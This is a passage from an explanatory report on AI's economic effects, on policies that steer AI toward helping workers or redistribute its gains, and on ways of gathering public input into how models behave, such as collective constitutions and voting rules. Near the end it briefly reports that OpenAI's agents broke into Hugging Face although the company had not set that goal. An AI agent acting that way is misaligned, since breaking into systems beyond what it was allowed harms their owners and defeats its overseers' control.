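A small gain in output could come with large losses for some workers. If machines took over all of that 5 per cent of work, the people who do it now would have to find other work, while the economy gained only 0.7 per cent. A government that taxes wages more heavily than profits could lose revenue even though the country became slightly richer. Acemoglu's low estimate is therefore consistent with his signing the "We Must Act Now" statement.

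### Forecasts that depend on how far AI progresses

A forecast of growth combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how the economy will respond. Suppose one economist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of very capable AI, with growth of 6 per cent a year if it arrives and 2.1 per cent otherwise. Another puts the chance at 50 per cent, but expects growth of only 3 per cent with it and 2 per cent without. Both forecast average growth of about 2.5 per cent, but their forecasts for growth with very capable AI differ by three percentage points.

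To separate the two guesses, Karger and colleagues asked for conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what would happen if a particular scenario came true. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, moderate progress 47 per cent and slow progress 39 per cent.

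The table shows each group's median forecast of annual American economic growth.

| Group | 2045–49, whatever AI does | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Press accounts can be imprecise about the source of a figure. The Hindustan Times article attributes the 5.3 per cent figure to AI researchers, but nearly half of the AI experts worked at think tanks and other policy organisations.

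Even 5.3 per cent is far below the growth of around 30 per cent a year that some writers on AI consider possible. To explain their modest forecasts, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars.

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about the future of AI and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues later reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the total spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about growth within each AI scenario accounted for 16.1 per cent of the spread, while disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

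If that is right, a government will settle more of the disagreement by tracking how quickly firms adopt AI than by commissioning another capability test. But the division depends on how the researchers defined the scenarios. The "rapid" scenario sets no upper limit on capabilities, so one economist may imagine AI slightly better than people while another imagines AI far better than people. Their disagreement about capabilities would then count as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because most forecasters described similar capabilities when explaining their forecasts.

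Another weakness is that only about 3 per cent of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. People with the most extreme expectations may be missing from the sample, and the historical data shown on the screen may have pulled forecasts towards the past. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely but gave similar economic forecasts.

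The job forecasts matter for the design of benefits. If progress is rapid, economists expect the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050. They expect it to fall to about 59 per cent if progress is slow, so they attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI. Yet even with rapid progress they expect unemployment of only 6 per cent, one point above their general forecast, because people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. A law that paid extra support only when unemployment rose sharply could miss most of these people.

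Forecasts don't settle which policy to choose, however. Economists expected a job guarantee to increase participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey, but only 13.7 per cent supported it, compared with 57.1 per cent of the public. Among economists, 71.8 per cent supported retraining. A government can also prepare for several outcomes without choosing one forecast. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Anthropic that matches policies to the severity of the disruption, from training grants to sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds).

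### Studying models that companies have already replaced

Careful studies take time, and companies may replace the model being studied before the results appear. Hanney, in *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, complains that economists are running trials of tools that are already out of date and may not publish the results for another five years. He wants them to spend more time on scenarios and models of whole economies. Empiricrafting makes a similar criticism of an influential study of call-centre staff who used a very early language model. It showed that AI could help such workers, but not whether a later model would replace them.

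Estimates of the size of an effect can go out of date quickly. According to Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete raised commits by about 40 per cent, but all three generations of tools together raised them by 180 per cent. A manager relying on a good study of the first generation would have had the wrong number within four years. The way the gain shrank between writing code and releasing software was much more stable. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, while agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. Findings about how people and organisations limit a gain may therefore stay useful for longer than findings about how well a particular model performs.

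Building a scenario also requires numerical estimates. For example, anyone repeating Acemoglu's calculation needs to know how much AI reduces the cost of a task, and trials are a good source for that estimate. When a new model makes the estimate obsolete, a forecaster can replace it and keep the rest of the calculation.

Faster data don't always help either. He and colleagues used monthly records to try to measure how much each of three new models had added to output. When they repeated the analysis with an invented release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as for the real ones, so they could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. A company could separate the two with the kind of randomised rollout suggested earlier for research teams.

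The evidence that can inform a decision depends on how long the decision can wait. A developer planning a release next month has to rely on forecasts and perhaps a small trial. A government redesigning its taxes or training programmes for the next decade has time to use payroll data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues now publish indicators that track their findings. But those indicators cover American workers. Hanney worries that AI will first replace the call-centre and other basic service work that countries such as Pakistan and the Philippines sell to richer ones, and American payrolls would not record those losses. He suggests comparing AI adoption in rich countries with changes in the work they outsource. Economists could begin this comparison without running a trial.

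## Steering AI toward helping workers or replacing them

Developers choose how to design AI, though most forecasts of jobs and output take the design as given. The same money could pay for a system that replaces radiologists or one that helps nurses read scans. In the theory of directed technical change, such choices depend on profit, and prices, policy and past research determine which kinds of invention are most profitable. If the theory holds for AI, a government worried about workers can try to change what developers build, as well as compensate people who are made worse off.

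### What makes an invention pay

The best evidence that inventors respond to prices comes from energy. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) cites research on air conditioners, which became cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices rose. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) describes ample later evidence of the same kind.

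Acemoglu and colleagues model an economy with clean and dirty energy, in which researchers work on whichever promises more profit. The profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d} = \frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d} \times \left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} \times \frac{L_c}{L_d} \times \frac{A_c}{A_d}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the chance that research succeeds, $p$ is the price of each kind of energy, and $L$ is the number of workers in each sector, which determines how many new machines inventors can sell there. $A$ is the quality of the existing technology, which new research builds on, and $\alpha$ is the share of income spent on machines, about a third.

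The less advanced technology has the higher price, which attracts researchers, but it has a smaller market and less past research to build on. If customers can easily switch between the two kinds of energy, these disadvantages outweigh the higher price, and researchers keep improving the more advanced technology. If customers need both kinds together, researchers work on the less advanced one.

For AI, the two technologies would be tools that replace workers and tools that help them. High wages make replacement more profitable, just as expensive oil makes efficient air conditioners more profitable. Replacement tools may also have the larger market, if companies already plan to buy them.

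### Why early support can be cheaper

Suppose dirty technology is twice as good as clean technology, and either improves by 2 per cent a year when researchers work on it. The elasticity of substitution between them, $\varepsilon$, is 3. Once prices and market sizes have adjusted, relative profit in the model is roughly

$$\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)} = \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{4/3} \approx 0.40.$$

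A clean project therefore earns 40 cents for every dollar that a dirty one earns, and a government would need a subsidy of about 150 per cent to redirect researchers. Clean technology would catch up after 35 years, and researchers would then prefer it without a subsidy. If the government waited ten years, dirty technology would be 2.4 times as good as clean technology, and the subsidy would have to start at about 230 per cent and last 45 years.

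Late support also means a longer period of slow growth, because researchers spend more years improving the inferior technology. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the total cost of delay, including damage from warming, as a permanent percentage cut in consumption:

| Elasticity of substitution | Discount rate | Ten-year delay | Thirty-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 8.50% | 16.49% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.69% | 0.79% |
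| 3 | 0.1% | 2.30% | 5.52% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.04% | 0.20% |

In the last row, delay does almost no harm, and even the best policy doesn't move research to clean technology until about year 50. So early support isn't always worth much. Temporary support also works only if customers can switch easily enough (an elasticity of at least 1.5 in this model). Otherwise the government has to intervene permanently.

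A carbon tax alone can redirect research, but in one version of the model it would have to start 40 times as high as it would if combined with a research subsidy. The tax works well for reducing current pollution but is an expensive way to influence what gets invented. By the same reasoning, a government that wants tools for nurses should probably fund research on them before it taxes automation heavily enough to deter developers from pursuing it.

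Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, challenges the need for a "big push" toward clean technologies. They can build on knowledge from dirty ones, which lets them catch up faster and can prevent the economy from getting stuck with dirty technologies. AI tools that help workers and those that replace them also have much in common, since a better underlying model improves both. The argument for early support is therefore weak for the models themselves, but stronger for whatever the two kinds of tool don't share, such as records of how nurses work.

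### Two projects and one tax

Suppose a developer has the staff for only one of two projects.

| Project | Developer | Workers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which replaces workers | 100 | −40 | 60 |
| B, which helps them | 90 | 20 | 110 |

The developer chooses A, although society would gain 50 more from B. A tax on A or a subsidy for B would change the choice if it were more than 10. Economists would usually prefer to charge or reward the developer for each project's full effect on other people. With a tax of 40 on A and a subsidy of 20 for B, the developer would earn 60 from A or 110 from B, the same amounts society gains, and would choose B.

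To find the smallest subsidy that works, the government needs to know the developer's profit from each project. The developer knows these profits better and has a reason to exaggerate the gap between them. To set the full tax and subsidy, the government needs to know only the effects on workers, though these are hard to measure too. The same rates also work for projects the government doesn't know about. If another developer could earn only 30 from B, society would gain 60 from A and 50 from B. The full tax and subsidy would leave that developer with the same amounts, so it would choose A, the better project for society. With a tax of 60 on A and the same subsidy, it would choose B instead.

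A rough estimate is enough for the first developer, which would still switch if the government put the combined effect on workers at 11 instead of 60. But the government does need to count everyone affected. If A also saved its customers 60 beyond what they paid, A would be worth 120 to society, and taxing it would do harm.

*Distorted Innovation* (2023) defends this kind of intervention as a middle course between leaving innovation to the market and older industrial policy, which required officials to judge which sectors were promising. It argues that companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, but that the market can systematically push them in the wrong direction. To correct this, officials only have to estimate side effects, though they still need to be able to tell different types of technology apart.

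### When redistribution is the better tool

A government could also let developers build whatever produces the most and then share out the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) find in *Steering Technological Progress* that steering becomes more attractive as the social safety net becomes less efficient.

Suppose one technology brings owners 80 and workers 30, while a more worker-friendly one brings each group 50. The first produces 110 in total and the second 100. If transfers cost nothing, the government should choose the first technology and move 20 from owners to workers. Workers would then have 50, as under the second technology, and owners would have 60 instead of 50. But taxes discourage some work and investment, and running the system costs money. If a third of every transfer is lost, owners have to give up 30 for workers to receive 20, which leaves each group with 50, the same as under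 the second technology. If more than a third is lost, steering toward the second technology is better.

Korinek and Stiglitz identify three things that make an innovation good for workers: it complements their labour, it involves goods that take a lot of labour to produce, and it helps workers with relatively low incomes. An earlier version (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) gives the example of intelligent assistants that make people more productive.

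If AI reduces the value of labour, workers need more help, so steering at first becomes more desirable. Once labour's value falls past a critical point, steering becomes less effective, and Korinek and Stiglitz recommend shifting towards redistribution. Suppose the worker-friendly technology can now raise workers' income by only 5 but still reduces total output by 10. Everyone else then loses 15, so giving workers the same 5 through a transfer is better unless more than two thirds of the money taken is lost in the process. If employers no longer need people at all, no design can raise wages, and they would direct progress at human well-being instead of labour productivity.

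A robot tax, one of their applications, has the same limit. If a robot can do a job for 20 dollars an hour, no employer will pay a person more than 20 dollars for the same work. A tax of 5 dollars an hour raises that maximum to 25 dollars. If the robot's cost falls to 5 dollars, the tax has to be 20 dollars to keep wages at 25, and customers pay five times what the work would cost without the tax.

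### Three proposals from autumn 2026

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told a Harvard audience on 23 September that his team wanted to see whether the company could "operationalize directed technical change". The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that he was unsure whether this was possible. He wants the company to understand the trade-offs between public benefit and profit in its decisions.

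In the example, Anthropic would learn from such research that choosing B costs it 10 and benefits society by 50. This would be useful to know, but Anthropic would still lose the 10. A rival might also build A, and workers would then lose 40 anyway. A company acting alone can probably do the most when the two projects are about equally profitable, or when nobody has yet tried to sell B. McCrory doesn't want Anthropic to make such choices alone, and hopes his team's research will help society make them.

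Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, proposed a research programme for collaborative agents in October. They don't oppose automation in general, but they think too much AI research aims at automating all human work. They blame economic incentives and the culture of computer science. Three of the problems they want researchers to solve are:

- **Making the work visible.** A "white-box" agent would show its sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person could correct them. Software developers already have this, because coding agents write source code that people can read. If agents produced only finished programs in machine code, Unger and Narayanan argue, they would replace programmers instead of helping them.
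- **Answering quickly.** Someone who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question isn't having a conversation. Today's users must choose between fast, superficial chatbots and thorough agents that interrupt their concentration.
- **Letting people steer throughout.** At present a person usually gives an agent a task, leaves, and checks the result. A collaborative agent would accept guidance while it worked.

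The first problem fits the theory well. Public code repositories record every step of software development, but law and medicine have no comparable records, so past work gives programmers' tools an advantage. The climate model favours early support, which here could mean public funding for such records. But the same records can train a system to do the whole job, and Unger and Narayanan report that companies are already collecting them for that purpose. Being able to inspect an agent's steps doesn't guarantee good results for workers either. Agents' work is easiest to inspect in software, yet hiring of beginners has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI. Remote work may explain much of that decline.

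According to ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026), Acemoglu wants policies that create corporate demand for pro-worker tools, show that these tools work, open the market to new business models, and pay for the necessary infrastructure. He thinks businesses plan for automation because they expect developers to offer nothing else, while developers build it because they expect businesses to want it.

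Suppose a tool for nurses costs 50 to develop and earns 10 from each hospital that buys it. Eight hospitals would use it, but only after retraining their staff, and none will retrain for a tool that doesn't exist. The developer expects no customers and doesn't build it, so the developer and the hospitals all miss out on a profitable product. If five public hospitals promised to buy the tool, the developer would cover its costs, and the other three could see it working before they decided. The government would then have no reason to keep supporting it. Public purchasing and demonstration projects seem the easiest of Acemoglu's four policies to try, because a failure would cost little and would show that there wasn't enough demand.

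The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. Brookings, which houses the project, lists policies that include a voice for workers, legal protection against "expertise theft", and looser licensing rules. Stronger rights over expertise could slow collection of the records that Unger and Narayanan want, and would also let workers demand payment or refuse to help train a replacement.

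### When a tool helps one worker and displaces another

Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who moderated McCrory's talk, asked whether a model that replaced his research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory said it would be both. If Furman gained 30 from the model and the assistant lost 50 in pay, workers as a group would lose 20. A survey of the model's users would record only Furman's gain, and the Anthropic Economic Index would also miss the assistant's loss.

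Looser licensing has the same problem. An AI tool that lets nurses do some of the work now reserved for doctors is pro-worker only for nurses, because it makes their skills more valuable and doctors' skills less so.

Furman's example is a strong objection to subsidising any product labelled "augmentation", but a weaker one to a policy based on effects, since a government can add up gains and losses across workers and give more weight to low incomes. If a dollar matters twice as much to the assistant, the net loss of 20 becomes a net loss of 70. But officials would have to track people who never use the product, possibly for years, because the assistant might find a better job or miss the training that would have made him a professor.

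McCrory expects AI to widen inequality among workers, because the people adopting it tend to be better paid. A subsidy for tools that help their users could therefore mostly benefit people who already earn a lot.

### How much a developer controls

A law firm can use a general-purpose model to help its junior lawyers or to stop hiring them. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) attributes whether AI helps or replaces workers in each application partly to design and partly to how someone chooses to use it. This makes a tax on automation difficult to apply to the model's developer, who may see nearly identical requests from firms that use the model to help workers and firms that use it to replace them.

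A developer controls its own applications and their default settings, and it can train a model to ask for a person's judgement. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's use is in the developer's own applications, and a redesign shifts a quarter of that use from replacing workers to collaborating with them. Only 7.5 per cent of the model's total use would change, and customers who wanted full automation may leave for a rival.

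Buyers do sometimes have a commercial reason to prefer tools built for collaboration, though. The Atlantic's article points out that a tool that tries to automate a task and fails also makes a poor collaborator, because it can undermine the expertise of the person who has to catch its mistakes. This gives buyers a reason to choose collaborative tools for work that AI can't yet do reliably. That reason weakens as models improve, which is also when workers may need it most.

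Governments could also lower payroll taxes to influence employers rather than developers. A lower payroll tax makes it cheaper to keep a worker, whichever AI model the firm uses, and so reduces the incentive to invent technology that replaces workers. Officials don't have to classify software by whether it helps or replaces workers, but they must make up the lost revenue elsewhere.

### Adapting to whatever developers build

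The alternative to steering AI is to help people cope with the technology that arrives. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for managing disruption from advanced AI. They consider people's agency and democratic power, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and whether a policy would hold up in different scenarios. Both work at Google DeepMind, whose DeepMind Institute published the essay.

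By these criteria, steering does best on agency, since people who earn good wages keep some bargaining power and depend less on the state. It does worse on feasibility, because of the information it requires, and on durability, because it stops working if AI can do nearly every job more cheaply than people can.

A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares twenty-four policies and recommends a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. A negative income tax pays people whose earnings fall below a set level. If the level were 30,000 dollars and the government paid half of any shortfall, someone with no earnings would receive 15,000. A worker whose pay fell from 40,000 to 10,000 would receive 10,000, leaving her 20,000 dollars worse off than before. The government could calculate her payment from her tax return, without determining whether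 AI had caused the fall.

Multiple AI agents produced the recommendation in an automated evaluation, so it is better treated as an organised set of judgements than as evidence of how the policy would perform. But combining a negative income tax with steering is sensible, because the tax protects people if steering fails, and successful steering would make the tax cheaper by keeping wages up. Brookings (2026) similarly recommends a mixture of "brakes" on automation, "steers" for employers and workers, "buffers" such as a stronger safety net, and broader "shifts".

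If nobody earned anything, the negative income tax would pay everyone the same amount, making it a universal basic income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a basic income is expensive and might reduce work and productivity, but accepts that some form of it may become necessary under nearly full automation. In a fast-growing economy, a fixed payment would soon become small relative to incomes. If it started at 20 per cent of average income and incomes grew by 10 per cent a year, it would be worth 3 per cent of average income after twenty years. The paper therefore suggests linking the payment to total output or capital. The government would also have to decide whether to tax capital or AI, because taxes on wages could no longer raise much of the money.

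## Finding out how the public wants AI systems to behave

Voters don't elect the people who decide how an AI model behaves. Suppose a father asks a chatbot how to unlock his teenage daughter's phone. The model can refuse, help after a warning about her privacy, or simply help. Reasonable people disagree about which is best, but the developer has to choose because the model must respond somehow. The developer's staff are mostly well-paid technical specialists in a few cities, so their preferences are a poor guide to everyone else's.

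Some developers now publish how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released an 84-page constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft released a code of conduct for its models in September. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Microsoft rejects the idea that a model's own welfare could matter, while Anthropic is deeply uncertain. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed Anthropic's constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official, but they were not a sample of the public. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the reviewers, noted that Anthropic doesn't claim its constitution comes from the governed.

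### Surveys, online deliberation and assemblies

An opinion survey asks the same questions of a sample of people that resembles the population. With 1,000 randomly chosen people, the share who answer yes to a yes-or-no question will usually be within three percentage points of the share in the whole population. Surveys are quick and cheap, but the developer writes the questions, and many respondents will never have considered the topic.

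Online deliberation lets participants write the statements themselves. On Polis, a widely used platform, people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's short statements. Software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group accepts. It gives each statement a "group-aware consensus" score by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees.

Suppose two groups make up 65 and 35 per cent of the participants. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, its overall support is 72 per cent and its score is 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.29. If 72 per cent of each group agree, overall support is the same but the score is 0.52. Polis can handle large numbers of participants, and Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) reports that more than 18,000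 people used it in a Finnish consultation. But participants only vote on statements and don't discuss them, so calling the process "deliberation" overstates what they do.

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people meet several times, learn about a subject, debate it and write recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a recent panel on democracy, with AI as one of its topics. About 150 people from all 27 EU countries met for three sessions over three months and produced 23 recommendations. Members have time to change their minds, but each costs far more than a survey respondent, and a random sample of 150 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Three months is also too slow for decisions about a single model release, so assemblies are better suited to setting general rules.

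### The public constitution of 2023

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to write a constitution and then trained a model on it. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the procedure:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
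2. Participants started with 21 statements from the researchers and had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
4. They kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time.
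5. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on these instructions and another, in exactly the same way, on Anthropic's constitution.

Polis found two groups, and the lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. The score multiplies the levels of support in each group, so a statement equally popular in both needed about 85 per cent support in each. If the software had found four groups, the same 85 per cent would have scored only 0.52. The result therefore depends on technical choices, such as how the software groups people, as well as on what people think.

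About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters found them about equally helpful. A second comparison used a measure that is labelled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its results table. Anthropic's model scored 22 Elo points higher, equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100, but because the labels conflict, it isn't entirely clear which model was safer.

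The public's model explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model declined to answer. But the public's model declined political questions more often than the other model did, so its answers matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well. People apparently wanted a model that keeps out of politics rather than one that shares their views. A developer that trained its model to imitate the average answer in opinion polls would have missed this preference.

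The experiment had only a small effect on the product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution is still a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus only partly answers this objection, because it protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to put them in their own group. If one in twenty members of a group rejects a statement and the rest accept it, the group still shows 95 per cent support.

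A model may also fail to follow the rules that the public wrote. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tested how closely such models follow particular principles. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank told the Harvard audience that he couldn't promise Claude would always follow its constitution.

### OpenAI's consultation in 2025

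OpenAI sets out its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and the company published a larger effort, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. In the latter, about 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests for which the best answer was a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec.

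People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure refers to choosing the better of two answers, guessing at random would score about 50 per cent. The average doesn't show whether everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or some people disagreed with most of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on human preferences, so its interpretation of the Spec may already have reflected what people like. Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

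With the help of an AI system, OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally. It adopted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed some, and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. LLMBase, an AI news site, reports lasting disagreements over content boundaries and political engagement, and observes that organisations more easily accept public input that fits their existing values.

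That is a fair criticism, but OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution about political content. Participants judged one answer at a time and had no reason to think about millions of tailored messages. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that such messages are a real danger. OpenAI could have explained the danger and asked the same people again, but it admits that it never checked its final proposals with them. It also published no measurement of how much the adopted changes affected its models' answers. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of consultation.

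### How the voting order can decide the result

Even a developer that asked everyone and accepted every answer would have to combine the answers somehow. Suppose three equally large groups rank the ways of handling the father's request:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Refuse | Warn | Comply |
| Informative | Warn | Comply | Refuse |
| Blunt | Comply | Refuse | Warn |

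The blunt group prefers refusing to warning because it dislikes being lectured. Two of the three groups prefer refusing to warning, two prefer warning to complying, and two prefer complying to refusing. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever response the developer chooses, two thirds of people would have preferred the same alternative.

If people vote on two options and then on the winner against the third, the order decides everything:

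| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or warn | Refuse | Refuse or comply | Comply |
| Warn or comply | Warn | Warn or refuse | Refuse |
| Comply or refuse | Comply | Comply or warn | Warn |

The option that enters last always wins, so a developer that knew the rankings could get any result it wanted and truthfully say that a majority had voted for that result.

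Different voting rules can also pick different winners from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. For the father's request, the options could be refuse, warn and comply. Four voters rank them refuse, warn, comply; four rank them refuse, comply, warn; nine rank them warn, comply, refuse; four rank them comply, refuse, warn; and two rank them comply, warn, refuse.

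| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second | Comply, with 25 points against 24 and 20 |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places and transfer its votes | Refuse, by 12 to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | Compare every pair and ignore the narrowest majority in a cycle | Warn |

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings can avoid all such problems. He considered rules that work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank two options without regard to what people think of a third. With three or more options, the only such rule that always produces a consistent ranking is to let one person decide. Anyone who rejects that rule must therefore choose which of these properties, including consistency, to give up.

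### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers already use a voting rule, usually without saying so. In the training on people's comparisons described earlier, a "reward model" learns a score $r$ for each response from their choices. It assumes that people prefer response $y$ to response $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and rises with it. When the scores fit the data as well as possible,

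$$B(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma(r(y) - r(z)),$$

where $B(y)$ is how often people prefer $y$ to a randomly drawn alternative. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the response that wins most often on average gets the highest score. This is the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the result is exact only with unlimited data and a separate score for every response, so real training only approximates it.

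The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which may be one reason chatbots can sound bland. It is also sensitive to near-duplicates. In the example with three groups, every option gets the same number of points. Suppose a second refusal is added with slightly different wording, and everyone ranks it just below the first. With three points for first place, the original refusal gets six, complying gets five and warning gets four, so refusing wins although nobody has changed their mind. Adding a second version of complying instead would have made complying win. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident.

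Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that chooses among responses at random, with probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. In the cycle, an AI system using it would refuse, warn or comply with equal probability. This treats the groups equally and might suit creative writing. But it would be a poor safeguard against dangerous requests, because someone who asked five times would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one answer without a warning.

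### What social choice theorists recommend

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a voting rule openly, and to decide who gives feedback and in what form. They don't recommend one rule for every case. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the same set of answers, and a rule chosen in advance combines the rankings before the model learns from them. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer. The developer then simulates a representative population and combines its ratings. This is cheaper, but the simulated people might not vote as real people would.

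The rule for combining ratings also affects whether people answer honestly. Suppose three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, and the developer uses the average, which is 5. The first person can pull it down to 4 by claiming to rate it 0. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 whatever the first person says, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

Another way to handle disagreement is to build several models, or let each user choose. This works for tone or for how much a model says about politics, but not when the harm falls on people outside the conversation. The daughter has an interest in whether the model helps her father, even if he has chosen the version that always complies. Conitzer and colleagues also point out that separate models could end up in conflict with each other.

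### Who should control the objectives

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, wants the public to have more say over AI than a consultation would give them. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) describes AI as a system that maximises a measurable objective. He argues that many disputes are about the objective rather than whether the system achieves it. If an employer uses AI to reject job applicants who might join a union, better predictions harm those applicants more. In practice, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the objective.

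Kasy doesn't think markets or individual data rights can solve this. Suppose patients share their medical records with an insurer under perfect privacy protection, so that it learns nothing about any one of them. The insurer still learns which publicly visible traits predict a disease, and it can refuse to cover everyone with those traits, including people who never shared their records. He concludes that the people affected by AI's decisions should share control of its objectives. They could do this through randomly selected assemblies or "liquid democracy", in which people vote themselves or delegate their vote to someone they trust.

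The argument is most persuasive when a system has one clear objective and affects an identifiable group, such as drivers whose pay an app sets. A frontier model has many uses and affects almost everyone, so it is much harder to say who should vote on what. Kasy also plays down conflicts between people and machines. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though the company had not chosen that as a goal, and a democratically chosen goal would not have stopped them.

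A common objection is that the public doesn't know enough about AI. Anthropic's researchers screened out people unfamiliar with it because their pilot had produced poor data. That improved the answers but excluded people the model might still affect. Assemblies handle this better because they can teach their members first, though whoever picks the teachers gains influence.

Participation is also unequal. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and online consultations miss people without a good internet connection or free time. Random selection helps only if organisers pay participants and replace those who refuse with similar people.

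Foreigners and future generations have even less say. The public constitution came only from Americans, and about a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of laboratories and governments, to help slow frontier AI. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants such assemblies at the centre of international AI governance. A randomly selected global assembly of 150 would have about six American members. That would be fairer, but most of the laboratories are American, and the assembly would have no obvious way to make them comply. Conitzer and colleagues suggest representatives for those who can't take part, such as small children and animals. This could also work for future generations,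 although nobody could check whether the representatives were right about what those generations would want.

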